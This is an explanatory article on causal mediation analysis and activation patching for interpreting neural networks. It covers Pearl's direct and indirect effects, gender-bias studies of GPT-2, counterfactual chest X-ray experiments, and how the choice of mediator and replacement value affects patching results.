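# Causal mediation and related methods for explaining how inputs affect outputs in learned models

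## Causal models, mediators and trained networks

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of one variable on another into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate variable and the part that does not. Researchers first used it to study people, for example to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes directly from the drug and how much from something patients do because they are taking it. Since about 2020 they have also applied it to trained neural networks, where the intermediate variable can be a single unit of the network, a human-readable property of the input such as "has a yellow belly", or the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer.

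These methods rest on the interventionist view of causation, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt from the philosophy of science in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On this view, something is a cause if changing it changes the outcome. Correlation is not enough. People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than most to have a headache, but giving people aspirin doesn't cause headaches. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its usual causes would have made it.

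### The drug and the aspirin

The standard example also involves aspirin. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that has headache as a side effect. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, and the aspirin may act on the disease itself, or strengthen or weaken the drug. The drug is the treatment, the variable whose effect is under study. Recovery is the outcome. Aspirin is a mediator: the treatment affects it, and it in turn affects the outcome. (So is the headache, one step earlier on the same route. Which of them to study is the analyst's choice.)

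A structural causal model writes this down as a set of equations, one per variable, each saying how that variable comes about from its direct causes. With $X$ for the drug, $Z$ for aspirin and $Y$ for recovery:

$$Z = f_Z(X, U_Z), \qquad Y = f_Y(X, Z, U_Y)$$

The $U$ terms stand for everything else relevant about the patient, such as age or pain tolerance. Once the $U$ terms and the treatment have values, the equations determine the other variables. To intervene on aspirin, one replaces the equation for $Z$ with a constant and recomputes $Y$. The variables that come before $Z$ keep their values.

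Suppose severe illness makes patients more likely to take aspirin and also slows their recovery. Severity is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other. Aspirin would look harmful in the hospital's records even if it did nothing. Assigning aspirin at random would remove this bias, because severity would no longer affect who takes it. Without such an intervention, the analyst must rely on assumptions about which confounders exist.

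The last term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patient under a different setting. Pearl writes $Y_x(u)$ for the value the outcome would take in unit $u$ (here, a patient) if the treatment were set to $x$. In one of his hypothetical examples, a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated, and the drug works for this patient only when aspirin is present. With $X$ for treatment, $Z$ for aspirin and $Y$ for recovery, the equations are $Z = X$ and $Y = XZ$. The patient recovers with the drug and does not recover without it. The patient also does not recover if given the drug while aspirin is held at zero, its value without treatment. Whether the drug works for this patient therefore depends on the value at which aspirin is held.

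Working that out takes a line of algebra on paper, but it is harder in a clinic. To learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment, a doctor has to treat the patient, who can then no longer serve in the untreated group. Nobody ever observes one unit under two treatments at once, a difficulty that the statistician Paul Holland named the "fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986.

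### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long piece of arithmetic that turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input is the brightness of each pixel. For a text, it is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which the network first converts into a list of numbers. The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function:

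$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

A neuron's output is a number called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the output of each layer is the input to the next. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, while the activations vary with the input.

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer contains a block of ordinary neurons and several attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Only attention heads move information between positions. Each layer adds its results to a running total at each position. The network finally converts the total at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts those scores into probabilities for the next token. An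 image classifier similarly ends with a probability for each label. Below, "component" means any part of a network whose activity a researcher can read and set, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer.

### Reading the network as a causal model

A trained network's arithmetic already has the form of a structural causal model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph." The input corresponds to the $U$ terms, the activations and outputs are the variables with equations, and the weights determine those equations. Overwriting an activation mid-run and letting the later layers recompute is an intervention in exactly the sense above.

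Geiger and colleagues give a toy example with four binary inputs. The first two feed a gate, $B_1$, and the last two feed another, $B_2$. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ, and a third gate, $C$, compares $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the same way. With inputs 0, 0, 1, 0, the gates give $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so $C = 0$. If an intervention fixes $B_2$ at 1, $C$ becomes 1, and changes to the third and fourth inputs no longer affect $C$ because they act on it only through $B_2$.

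Researchers can observe a trained network's output both with and without a treatment, which they cannot do with a patient. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapt Pearl's example, with a neuron in place of the aspirin and a change of wording as the treatment. Given "The nurse said that", the language model in their worked example assigned a probability of about 3.1 percent to "he" as the next word and about 22.4 percent to "she". With "nurse" changed to "man", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 percent. Both results are for the same unit, the sentence, because the first run does not affect the second. A researcher can also record a neuron's activity in the "man" run and write that value into the "nurse" run, which amounts to giving an untreated patient the aspirin they would have taken under treatment. Activation patching means replacing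 a component's activity in one run with its activity from another and recording how the output changes.

McGrath and colleagues remark that the difficulties here are almost the reverse of the usual ones. The researcher knows every parameter of the causal model, can read all its variables at once, and can carry out as many interventions as the available computing power allows. But the model has an enormous number of parameters, and only its inputs and outputs have an obvious meaning. Unlike an epidemiologist studying aspirin, the researcher doesn't know in advance what a variable such as a single neuron represents.

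Researchers disagree somewhat about how much can be learned from access to a network's activations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) illustrate Pearl's three levels of causal question with a model that refuses harmful requests. The first level, association, is whether certain activations go along with refusals. The second, intervention, is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third, the counterfactual, is whether changing them would have produced a refusal for one particular prompt. They accept patching as evidence about average effects over a set of prompts, but call counterfactual claims about a single prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

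This objection looks too strict where the claim is only about activations. The weights are known and the arithmetic is deterministic, so rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed is the counterfactual. The objection applies once a researcher says that the activation stands for "refusal" or "honesty", because the swapped value may carry other things too, making it unclear what was supposed to stay fixed. Joshi and colleagues themselves say that when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers is an open question.

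### From path analysis to neural networks

The subject dates to around 1920, when the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced path analysis, which draws causes as arrows, gives each a linear coefficient, and multiplies the coefficients along a path to get that path's influence. In 1986 the social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny turned mediation into a short series of regressions, which became the routine test in psychology. James Robins and Sander Greenland gave a counterfactual account in 1992 that does not need the effects to be linear. In 2001 Pearl defined the indirect effect for nonlinear systems, a year after his own book had treated the concept as having no operational meaning. Neural networks are nonlinear almost everywhere, so the later applications depended on this step. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024; journal version June 2026)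 traces the first hints of the present wave to 2017 and 2018, when researchers began to intervene on activations and individual neurons. Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie applied mediation analysis to black-box models in 2019, though only to simple ones. In 2020 Vig and colleagues brought natural direct and indirect effects to language models, and Mueller and colleagues credit that work with popularising the approach. The basic experiments have changed little since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still tests whether a component matters by removing it or by patching in its activity from another run.

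### Three systems an explanation can be about

The discussion so far has concerned only the network. Many explanations of AI predictions are about something larger than the network, and their terminology does not always make this clear. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), for instance, uses the term "causal explanations" both for accounts of a model's mechanics and for accounts of the process that generates the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) drew a related distinction in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* for methods that divide a prediction among its input features, and argued that the right choice depends on the application.

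It helps to separate three systems: the network's own computation, from input numbers to output; the network together with the world that produces its inputs; and the process that produced the training data and, through the data, the weights. For example, if a network reads a chest X-ray and gives a probability of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), we can ask about each system whether the patient's sex affects the prediction.

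The network's computation contains no variable for the patient's sex, only pixels and the activations computed from them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adopts this reading of a medical image classifier, treating the pixels as causally independent and as jointly causing the output. A researcher can brighten the pixels where breast tissue appears, or overwrite an activation that correlates with sex, and measure how the output probability changes. This gives the exact effect of changing those pixels or that activation, but any conclusion about the effect of sex is the researcher's inference. If the network received the patient's sex as a separate input number, the researcher could change that number directly.

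If the causal model also includes the world that produced the image, sex becomes a proper variable upstream of the image, because it affects the body that the X-ray records. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that the shadow of the breast may hide an opacity in the lung, which is a problem for human radiologists too. The causal question is now what the X-ray would have looked like, and what the network would have predicted from it, if the same patient had been of the other sex with the same disease. The unit is again a person, and nobody can take that second X-ray, so the fundamental problem of causal inference returns.

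Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generate the missing counterfactual image instead. Their structural causal model treats sex, age, race, lung size and effusion as causes of the image. For each patient, they infer the background values that, together with those causes, account for the real image. They then keep everything else fixed and generate sixteen versions of the image, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. For an ordinary classifier trained on one large X-ray collection and tested on another, about 14 percent of the altered images fell on the opposite side of the decision threshold from the original.

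That number mixes sex with age, so it does not give the effect of sex alone. It also excludes any effect sex has on the image through lung size, because lung size is held fixed. The whole result depends on the image generator being causally correct, a limitation that Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge.

If the question is about the training process, the relevant intervention is to change the data set and retrain the network. Ibrahim and colleagues also did this. They removed most records of men with effusion and of women without it, so that the disease was correlated with being female in the remaining data. On unaltered test images, the classifier trained on the most skewed data did no worse than the one trained on all the data, with an average loss (a measure of error) of 0.443 against 0.444. On the altered images, its average loss was higher, at 0.699 against 0.594. Removing records also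 shrinks the training set, but any harm from that would probably have appeared on the unaltered images too. The correlation between sex and effusion in other patients' records had changed the network, and the standard test on unaltered images did not detect the change.

Either anatomy or training data could explain why chest X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed. They concluded that the main drivers in two widely used collections were factors specific to the data sets, not physiology. They studied gaps in accuracy, which are not quite the same as the effect of sex on one patient's prediction. Patching activations in the trained classifier could not have answered their question, because patching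 shows only what the network does with a given image. A hospital that wants to close the gap needs to know whether to change the way it takes X-rays or the records it trains on.

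## Total, direct and indirect effects

To split an effect inside a trained network, a researcher needs two versions of an input and a component to serve as the mediator. Let $x_0$ mean leaving the input unchanged and $x_1$ mean changing it, for instance from "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". Then $Y_{x_0}$ and $Y_{x_1}$ are the outputs on the original and changed texts. The mediator $M$, which corresponds to the aspirin $Z$ in the drug example, takes the values $M_{x_0}$ and $M_{x_1}$ on the two texts.

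Direct and indirect effects also need nested counterfactuals. $Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}$ is the output when the network receives the changed text but the mediator keeps its value from the original text. In the clinic, this would be a patient's recovery if they took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such terms "cross-world" because the treatment comes from one hypothetical world and the mediator from another. For a network, one patched run can compute such a term.

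### The four effects and the runs they need

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and everything downstream responds:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over units, which here are prompts. Two ordinary runs per prompt are enough.

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes but the mediator keeps its original value:

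$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

The researcher runs the model on the original text and records the output and the mediator's activity, then runs it on the changed text while replacing the mediator's activity with the recorded activity. Any remaining difference between the two outputs is an effect of the changed text through routes other than the mediator.

For the natural indirect effect, the treatment stays as it was and the mediator takes the value it would have had under the changed treatment:

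$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,M_{x_1}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

This is activation patching from the changed text into the original, and the model needs to process the changed text only as far as the mediator. Four outputs per prompt are therefore enough to compute all three effects, two from plain runs and two from patched runs.

The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at a value $m$ of the researcher's choosing:

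$$\text{CDE}(m) = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,m}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,m}]$$

Both runs use the same patched value $m$, so neither needs a value from an earlier run. However, the result can change with $m$, and choosing a sensible $m$ is a separate problem.

Pearl illustrates the difference with sex discrimination in hiring. The treatment is an applicant's sex, changed from male to female, and the mediator is the applicant's qualifications. The natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The natural indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men. The controlled direct effect compares men and women who all have the same fixed level of qualifications, which blocks the indirect route. There is no controlled indirect effect, because there is no variable to fix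 that would block the direct route.

Which direct effect matters depends on the decision. In Pearl's drug example, a manufacturer who might remove the headache side effect wants to know whether the drug would still work. The manufacturer needs the natural direct effect, because each patient would still take their usual amount of aspirin. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect at each aspirin dose.

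### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Their outcome is the odds of the word that goes against the stereotype. The probabilities of "he" and "she" (3.1 and 22.4 percent with "nurse", 31.5 and 2.4 percent with "man") give odds of about 0.14 and 13.1. Odds like these vary enormously between prompts, so Vig and colleagues measure each effect as a proportional change instead of a difference:

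$$\text{TE} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

(If the odds calculated from the percentages are not rounded, the result is about 93.8.) The direct and indirect effects use the same formula, with the odds from a patched run in the numerator.

Only part of that total effect of 92.6 is bias, because "he" is the right pronoun after "man". A model with no pronoun preference after "nurse" (odds of 1) would still have a total effect of about 12. A component that mediates the effect may therefore carry the meaning of "man" as well as a stereotype about nurses.

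The study of neurons combined 17 templates, such as "The … said that" and "The … cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, though prompts that share a template are not independent evidence. The treatment replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, and the mediators were neurons at the profession's position in the text. The average total effect was 112.3 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

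To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse, and "was screaming" fits the farmer. The treatment changes "she" to "he", and the mediator is a head's attention from the pronoun to each word. The main Winobias results exclude prompts with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the positive ones, so the findings about heads describe prompts on which the model already showed the bias. For GPT-2 small, this filter kept 87 of 160 prompts and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249.

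In both experiments, patching a small fraction of the components matched the effect of patching all of them. Vig and colleagues selected from GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads one at a time, always adding the head that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six selected came from layers 4 and 5. About 4 percent of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons, and more than half of that 4 percent were in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens) and the first hidden layer.

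Many of the other 134 heads lowered the joint effect when added, so ten well-chosen heads can produce the full effect while the effects of the rest partly cancel out. The effect was also concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other language models of the time. In BERT-large, which fills in blanks instead of predicting the next word, whether this concentration appeared depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

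### Why the separate effects do not sum

The head results have a convenient property. Patching each head separately and adding up the indirect effects gives nearly the same number as patching all heads at once, with a gap of between 0.7 and 11.3 percent depending on the model. For neurons the two numbers are nowhere near each other:

| GPT-2 version | Sum of separate indirect effects | All neurons together | Natural log of (1 + joint effect) |
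|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 6.8 | 130.9 | 4.9 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 4.8 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 4.6 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 5.4 |

The joint figure equals the total effect because replacing every neuron at the profession's position turns the "nurse" run into the "man" run. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons compound one another's effects.

The smallest system that behaves like this is Pearl's patient for whom the drug works only with aspirin, in the present notation $M = X$ and $Y = XM$. Let the treatment go from 0 to 1, and write each outcome as the treatment times the mediator:

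$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TE} &= 1 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0 = 1 \\
\text{NDE} &= 1 \cdot 0 - 0 \cdot 0 = 0 \\
\text{NIE} &= 0 \cdot 1 - 0 \cdot 0 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The drug cures the patient, yet both natural effects are zero. The natural direct effect measures what the drug does without the aspirin, the natural indirect effect measures what the aspirin does without the drug, and neither treatment does anything alone. The controlled direct effect is $m$, so it is 0 without aspirin and 1 with it.

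Two neurons can be related in the same way. If the output is $M_1 M_2$ and the change of wording moves both neurons from 0 to 1, patching both produces the whole effect. Patching either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tested neurons one by one would discard both.

The scale of measurement can also make effects multiply instead of add. Suppose two neurons each multiply the odds of "he" by 10, whatever the other does. Each has an effect of 9 on Vig and colleagues' scale, but together they multiply the odds by 100, an effect of 99 rather than 18. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects would add. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) similarly notes that, for risk ratios, the total effect is the product of the direct and indirect effects.

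The last column of the table gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If many neurons each multiplied the odds independently by a factor close to 1, their separate effects would sum to about the logarithm shown there. For GPT-2 small, that logarithm is 4.7 and the measured sum is 4.0. Much of the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 may therefore come from using ratios rather than from interactions between neurons. The comparison is not conclusive because it treats the average prompt as typical, and because early neurons act partly through later ones, so patching each neuron separately counts some effects more than once. In the large and XL models, the measured sums fall well below the logarithms, so interactions could account for more of the gap.

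### An identity that always holds

Direct and indirect effects do add up exactly if one of them refers to the reverse change. With $0 \to 1$ for the change from $x_0$ to $x_1$, Pearl's identity is

$$\text{TE}_{0 \to 1} = \text{NDE}_{0 \to 1} - \text{NIE}_{1 \to 0}$$

The reverse indirect effect starts from the changed text and gives the mediator its original value, so it equals $\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}]$. The direct effect contains the same patched run, so subtracting the reverse indirect effect from it cancels that term and leaves $\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$, the total effect. In the product example, the direct effect is $0$ and taking aspirin away from the treated patient changes recovery by $-1$, so the total effect is $0 - (-1) = 1$.

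Swapping the direct and indirect effects gives an equally valid decomposition, $\text{TE}_{0 \to 1} = \text{NIE}_{0 \to 1} - \text{NDE}_{1 \to 0}$. In the product example this is again $0 - (-1)$, but the direct term now accounts for the whole effect, so the arithmetic doesn't determine how much of the effect to attribute to each path.

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, turn this into a paradox about smoking, with blood pressure as the mediator and heart disease as the outcome. If the variables obeyed the product equations, an analyst using Pearl's identity would report that smoking more harms the heart entirely through blood pressure, but that smoking less helps it without involving blood pressure. Breaking a change into steps can produce a similar inconsistency. With $Y = X^2M$ and $M = X$, the effect of the step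 from $-1$ to 0 is entirely direct and that of the step from 0 to 1 is entirely indirect, yet the effect of the full change from $-1$ to 1 is entirely indirect.

Their remedy is to move the treatment in tiny steps, split the effect of each step into a direct and an indirect part, and add up each kind separately. In the product example, when the treatment stands at $x$, each part grows at rate $x$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives one half for each route, and reversing the change only flips the signs. This works well for a treatment like cigarettes per day, but is less useful for "nurse" and "man", which have no series of words between them.

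Many researchers avoid the minus sign by measuring the indirect effect from the changed run, as $\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}]$. This is how much of the effect disappears when the mediator goes back to its original value. Robins and Greenland called it the "total indirect effect" in 1992, and Ding's textbook calls it the natural indirect effect, the name Pearl gives to the other quantity. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, measure both effects from the changed run. The product example shows how much depends on this choice:

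| Where each effect starts | Direct | Indirect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the original run (Pearl's definitions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct from the original run, indirect from the changed run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both from the changed run | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total effect is 1 in every row. One paper may therefore report that a component has no indirect effect, while another reports that the same component in the same network mediates the entire effect. Below, "natural indirect effect" has Pearl's meaning.

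### When direct and indirect effects do add up

The amount by which Pearl's two effects miss the total is the interaction between the mediator and the rest of the system:

$$\text{INT} = \text{TE} - \text{NDE} - \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,M_{x_1}}] + \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

It is zero exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,\,M_{x_0}}] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0,\,M_{x_1}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}]$$

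This no-interaction condition requires that switching the mediator from its original to its changed value has the same average effect on the outcome, whichever text the rest of the network receives.

In linear systems, the total effect always equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Take $M = \alpha X$ and $Y = \beta X + \gamma M + \delta XM$, and move $X$ from 0 to 1. The direct effect is $\beta$, the indirect effect is $\alpha\gamma$, and the total is $\beta + \alpha\gamma + \alpha\delta$. When $\delta = 0$, the model is linear and the sum is exact. Otherwise the gap is $\alpha\delta$, which grows with how far the treatment moves the mediator and how strongly the two interact. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) calls the property that makes linear systems so easy "effect constancy". Without it, an analyst cannot find the indirect effect by subtracting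 a direct effect from the total, or by multiplying the effect of $X$ on $M$ by the effect of $M$ on $Y$.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that the leftover term tells researchers something about the system. For variables that are either 0 or 1, they split the total effect four ways:

$$\text{TE} = \text{CDE}(0) + \text{INT}_{\text{ref}} + \text{INT}_{\text{med}} + \text{NIE}$$

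The term $\text{INT}_{\text{med}}$ is the interaction defined above. $\text{INT}_{\text{ref}}$ is the interaction between the treatment and the level of the mediator present before treatment. The natural direct effect is the sum of $\text{INT}_{\text{ref}}$ and $\text{CDE}(0)$. Clownfish provide an example of mediated interaction. All clownfish are born male, and in a group one male turns female. The group of males is the treatment, the female is the mediator, and the outcome is offspring. Producing offspring requires both a male and a female, so the whole effect is mediated interaction.

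Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect for attention heads, which surprised them because a language model is far from linear. They checked the no-interaction condition by plotting its two sides against each other for every head and every Winobias prompt. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00, and an $R^2$ of 0.78. The condition therefore holds well overall, but with considerable scatter in individual cases.

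Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the running total at each position carries information around the component to later layers. They prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the input change moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how sharply the output curves as a function of the two. Changing "she" to "he" moves both the component and the bypass only a little, so the interaction stays small.

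The explanation predicts more interaction where the two prompts differ more, and their results roughly agree. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the natural indirect effect and again by the version that starts from the changed run. On a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word, singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On a task that changes the names in a sentence more extensively, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On Vig and colleagues' gender-bias task it was 0.603, lower than their near-perfect sums would suggest. One possible reason is that most heads have almost no effect on that task, so tiny differences can change their ranks.

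The task with names shows an interaction inside a network. The prompt mentions two people and repeats one of their names, and the model should finish with the other. The comparison prompt repeats no name. The outcome is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Head 9 in layer 9, by the usual numbering, copies the right name to the output. Inserting its activity from the normal prompt into the comparison run raises the outcome by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing that activity from the normal run lowers the outcome by only 0.294, which ranks the head twelfth by size of effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also lists this head among three that single-head patching nearly misses, although they contribute substantially in pairs.

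Other heads show the opposite pattern. Nine heads that detect the repeated name, or help detect it, all rank among the top 26 when the researchers remove their activity from the normal run. When the researchers insert that activity into the comparison run instead, eight of the nine fall outside the top 26, because the later heads that would use the information have nothing to apply it to. As in the product example, the activity matters only when the rest of the network is in the right state.

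Groups of heads also interact in ways that no single-head measurement can detect. An earlier study of GPT-2 small identified 26 heads as the circuit for this task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activity of those 26 with activity from the comparison prompt, the gap between the names fell by 4.75. Replacing only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone. The 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but they push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit's activity has been replaced.

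## Choosing the mediator and the value it is set to

The size of an indirect effect in a network depends on which part of the network researchers treat as the mediator and the value they set it to. A language model has thousands of possible mediators, and researchers can set any of them to values the network would never produce by itself.

### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

A whole layer is the coarsest option. Models have only a few dozen layers, so a researcher can test every one, even with a slow method. The trouble is that all the information on its way to the output has to pass through each layer. As Mueller and colleagues point out, replacing a layer's entire output with its output on another text simply gives the model's answer to that other text. The indirect effect then equals the total effect in every layer of every network, which tells the researcher nothing. (Replacing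 the output at a single position in the text avoids this.)

A mediation result can also be guaranteed in advance for less obvious reasons. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) study how language models pick up a labelling rule from examples. A typical prompt has twelve lines, each with a short sentence followed by an invented label such as "foo" or "bar", and then a final sentence whose label the model should supply. The outcome is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats (natural-log units). In the model Qwen3-4B, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt lowered the margin by 7.18 nats. Patching in everything that the label positions pass on to other positions, at every layer, reproduced the full drop. But Gao and Gao prove that any transformer would give this result, even one with random weights,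 because the two prompts are identical everywhere else. Patching only the content that attention heads copy from the label positions, in nine of the 36 layers, reproduced 86 percent of the drop. This second result was not guaranteed, so it does show where the model reads the labels.

Neurons and attention heads are smaller units, but a researcher can still list them all. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and many more neurons. But most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a head's output is a long list of numbers that usually serves several functions at once. A large indirect effect therefore shows that a neuron or head matters, but not what information it carries. Groups of neurons or heads can capture a concept that no single one does, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Ten heads can be chosen from GPT-2 small's 144 in about 770 trillion ways, so a search like the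 one in the GPT-2 gender study has to add heads one at a time.

Many researchers now look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of activations:

$$d = \alpha h_i + \beta h_j + \dots + b$$

The idea is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it spreads each concept over many neurons in its own proportions. Directions often correspond to something readable, such as typically female names, and changing them can steer a model quite precisely. But there are infinitely many of them, so finding one means training something extra. One option is a probe, a classifier that predicts a labelled concept from the activations. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, with no need to guess the concepts beforehand. Either way, the weights $\alpha$ and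 $\beta$ come from the search and not from the network under study. A probe may latch onto a property that merely goes along with the concept, and an optimised direction may express something that the network itself never uses. (Concept bottleneck models avoid the search because their designers assign units to named concepts during training.)

| Mediator | Number to search | What an effect can show | Main weakness |
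|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | A few dozen | Roughly where information sits | Too broad to explain how the model uses it |
| Attention head | Hundreds or thousands | Which heads bring in the relevant information | One head usually has several functions |
| Neuron | Layers times the width of a layer | Location, at the finest built-in unit | Responds to unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | Doubles with every added neuron | A concept spread over several neurons | Impossible to search exhaustively |
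| Direction | Infinite | Whether a readable concept affects the output | Depends on extra training |

The best mediator depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues think that knowing the right layer may be enough to edit a fact in a model. They recommend directions as a starting point for explaining behaviour, and spaces of several dimensions for testing a specific hypothesis. All of these may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly, for instance in the length of an activation vector regardless of its direction.

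### Activation patching in three runs

The most common form of activation patching uses a clean run, a corrupted run and a corrupted run with one activity restored. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, describe it for factual prompts such as "The capital of Italy is":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher records the probability of the right answer, "Rome", and the activity of every component.
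2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "Italy". The probability of "Rome" drops.
3. In the third run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher gives one component $C$ its activity from the clean run and lets the later layers recompute.

With $x$ for the clean prompt, $x^*$ for the corrupted one and $o$ for the right answer, the indirect effect is the probability that the restored activity brings back:

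$$\text{IE} = P_{x^*,\,\text{clean } C}[o] - P_{x^*}[o]$$

This is the natural indirect effect with the corrupted prompt as the original input and the clean prompt as the changed one. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where the fact matters. When the corruption is noise added to the subject, researchers call the method causal tracing.

Modica and colleagues traced facts through SpiritLM, which accepts both text and speech and is built on the text model Llama 2. With written prompts, SpiritLM's map was nearly identical to Llama 2's, with strong effects around the subject. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse, though still visible around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over to speech, and they cannot say why. Another possible explanation for the weaker effects is that the model is less sure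 of its answers to spoken prompts. The formula doesn't divide by the total effect, so lower confidence would shrink every indirect effect even if the same components played the same role.

A researcher can also start from the clean run and replace one component's activity with something else, which is usually called ablation. Ablation tests whether the answer depends on that activity, while restoring an activity tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back. To ablate a component, the researcher has to choose what to replace its activity with.

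### Zero, an average, noise or another input

Setting a component to zero tests what the model would do if the component contributed nothing. Geiger and colleagues compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, which damage part of a brain to learn what it does. But zero is not necessarily a neutral value for a network. In Qwen3-4B, heads attend to the first word of the prompt when nothing in it is relevant to them. When Gao and Gao zeroed the content these heads read from that word, on prompts where no label repeats, the margin fell by 0.34 nats. It fell by 1.50 nats when they substituted the content from another prompt. The later layers evidently rely on that content to some extent, and neither replacement simply removes its effect.

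Replacing a component's output with its average tests what would happen if the component behaved typically, with no information about this particular input. The result depends on which prompts the average is taken over. An average over prompts for the same task keeps the information those prompts share, such as the fact that there are two labels to choose between, while an average over ordinary text removes that as well. The average can also be a value the component never outputs. Suppose a component outputs $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, and a later layer squares the output. The square is always 1 in normal operation, but replacing the component's output with its average of 0 makes the square 0.

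Adding noise to a value tests how much the output depends on that precise value. Causal tracing adds the noise to the input, which shows what the model outputs when the prompt no longer identifies its subject. This is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but a noisy version of "Italy" corresponds to no word, and the result may depend on how much noise the researcher adds.

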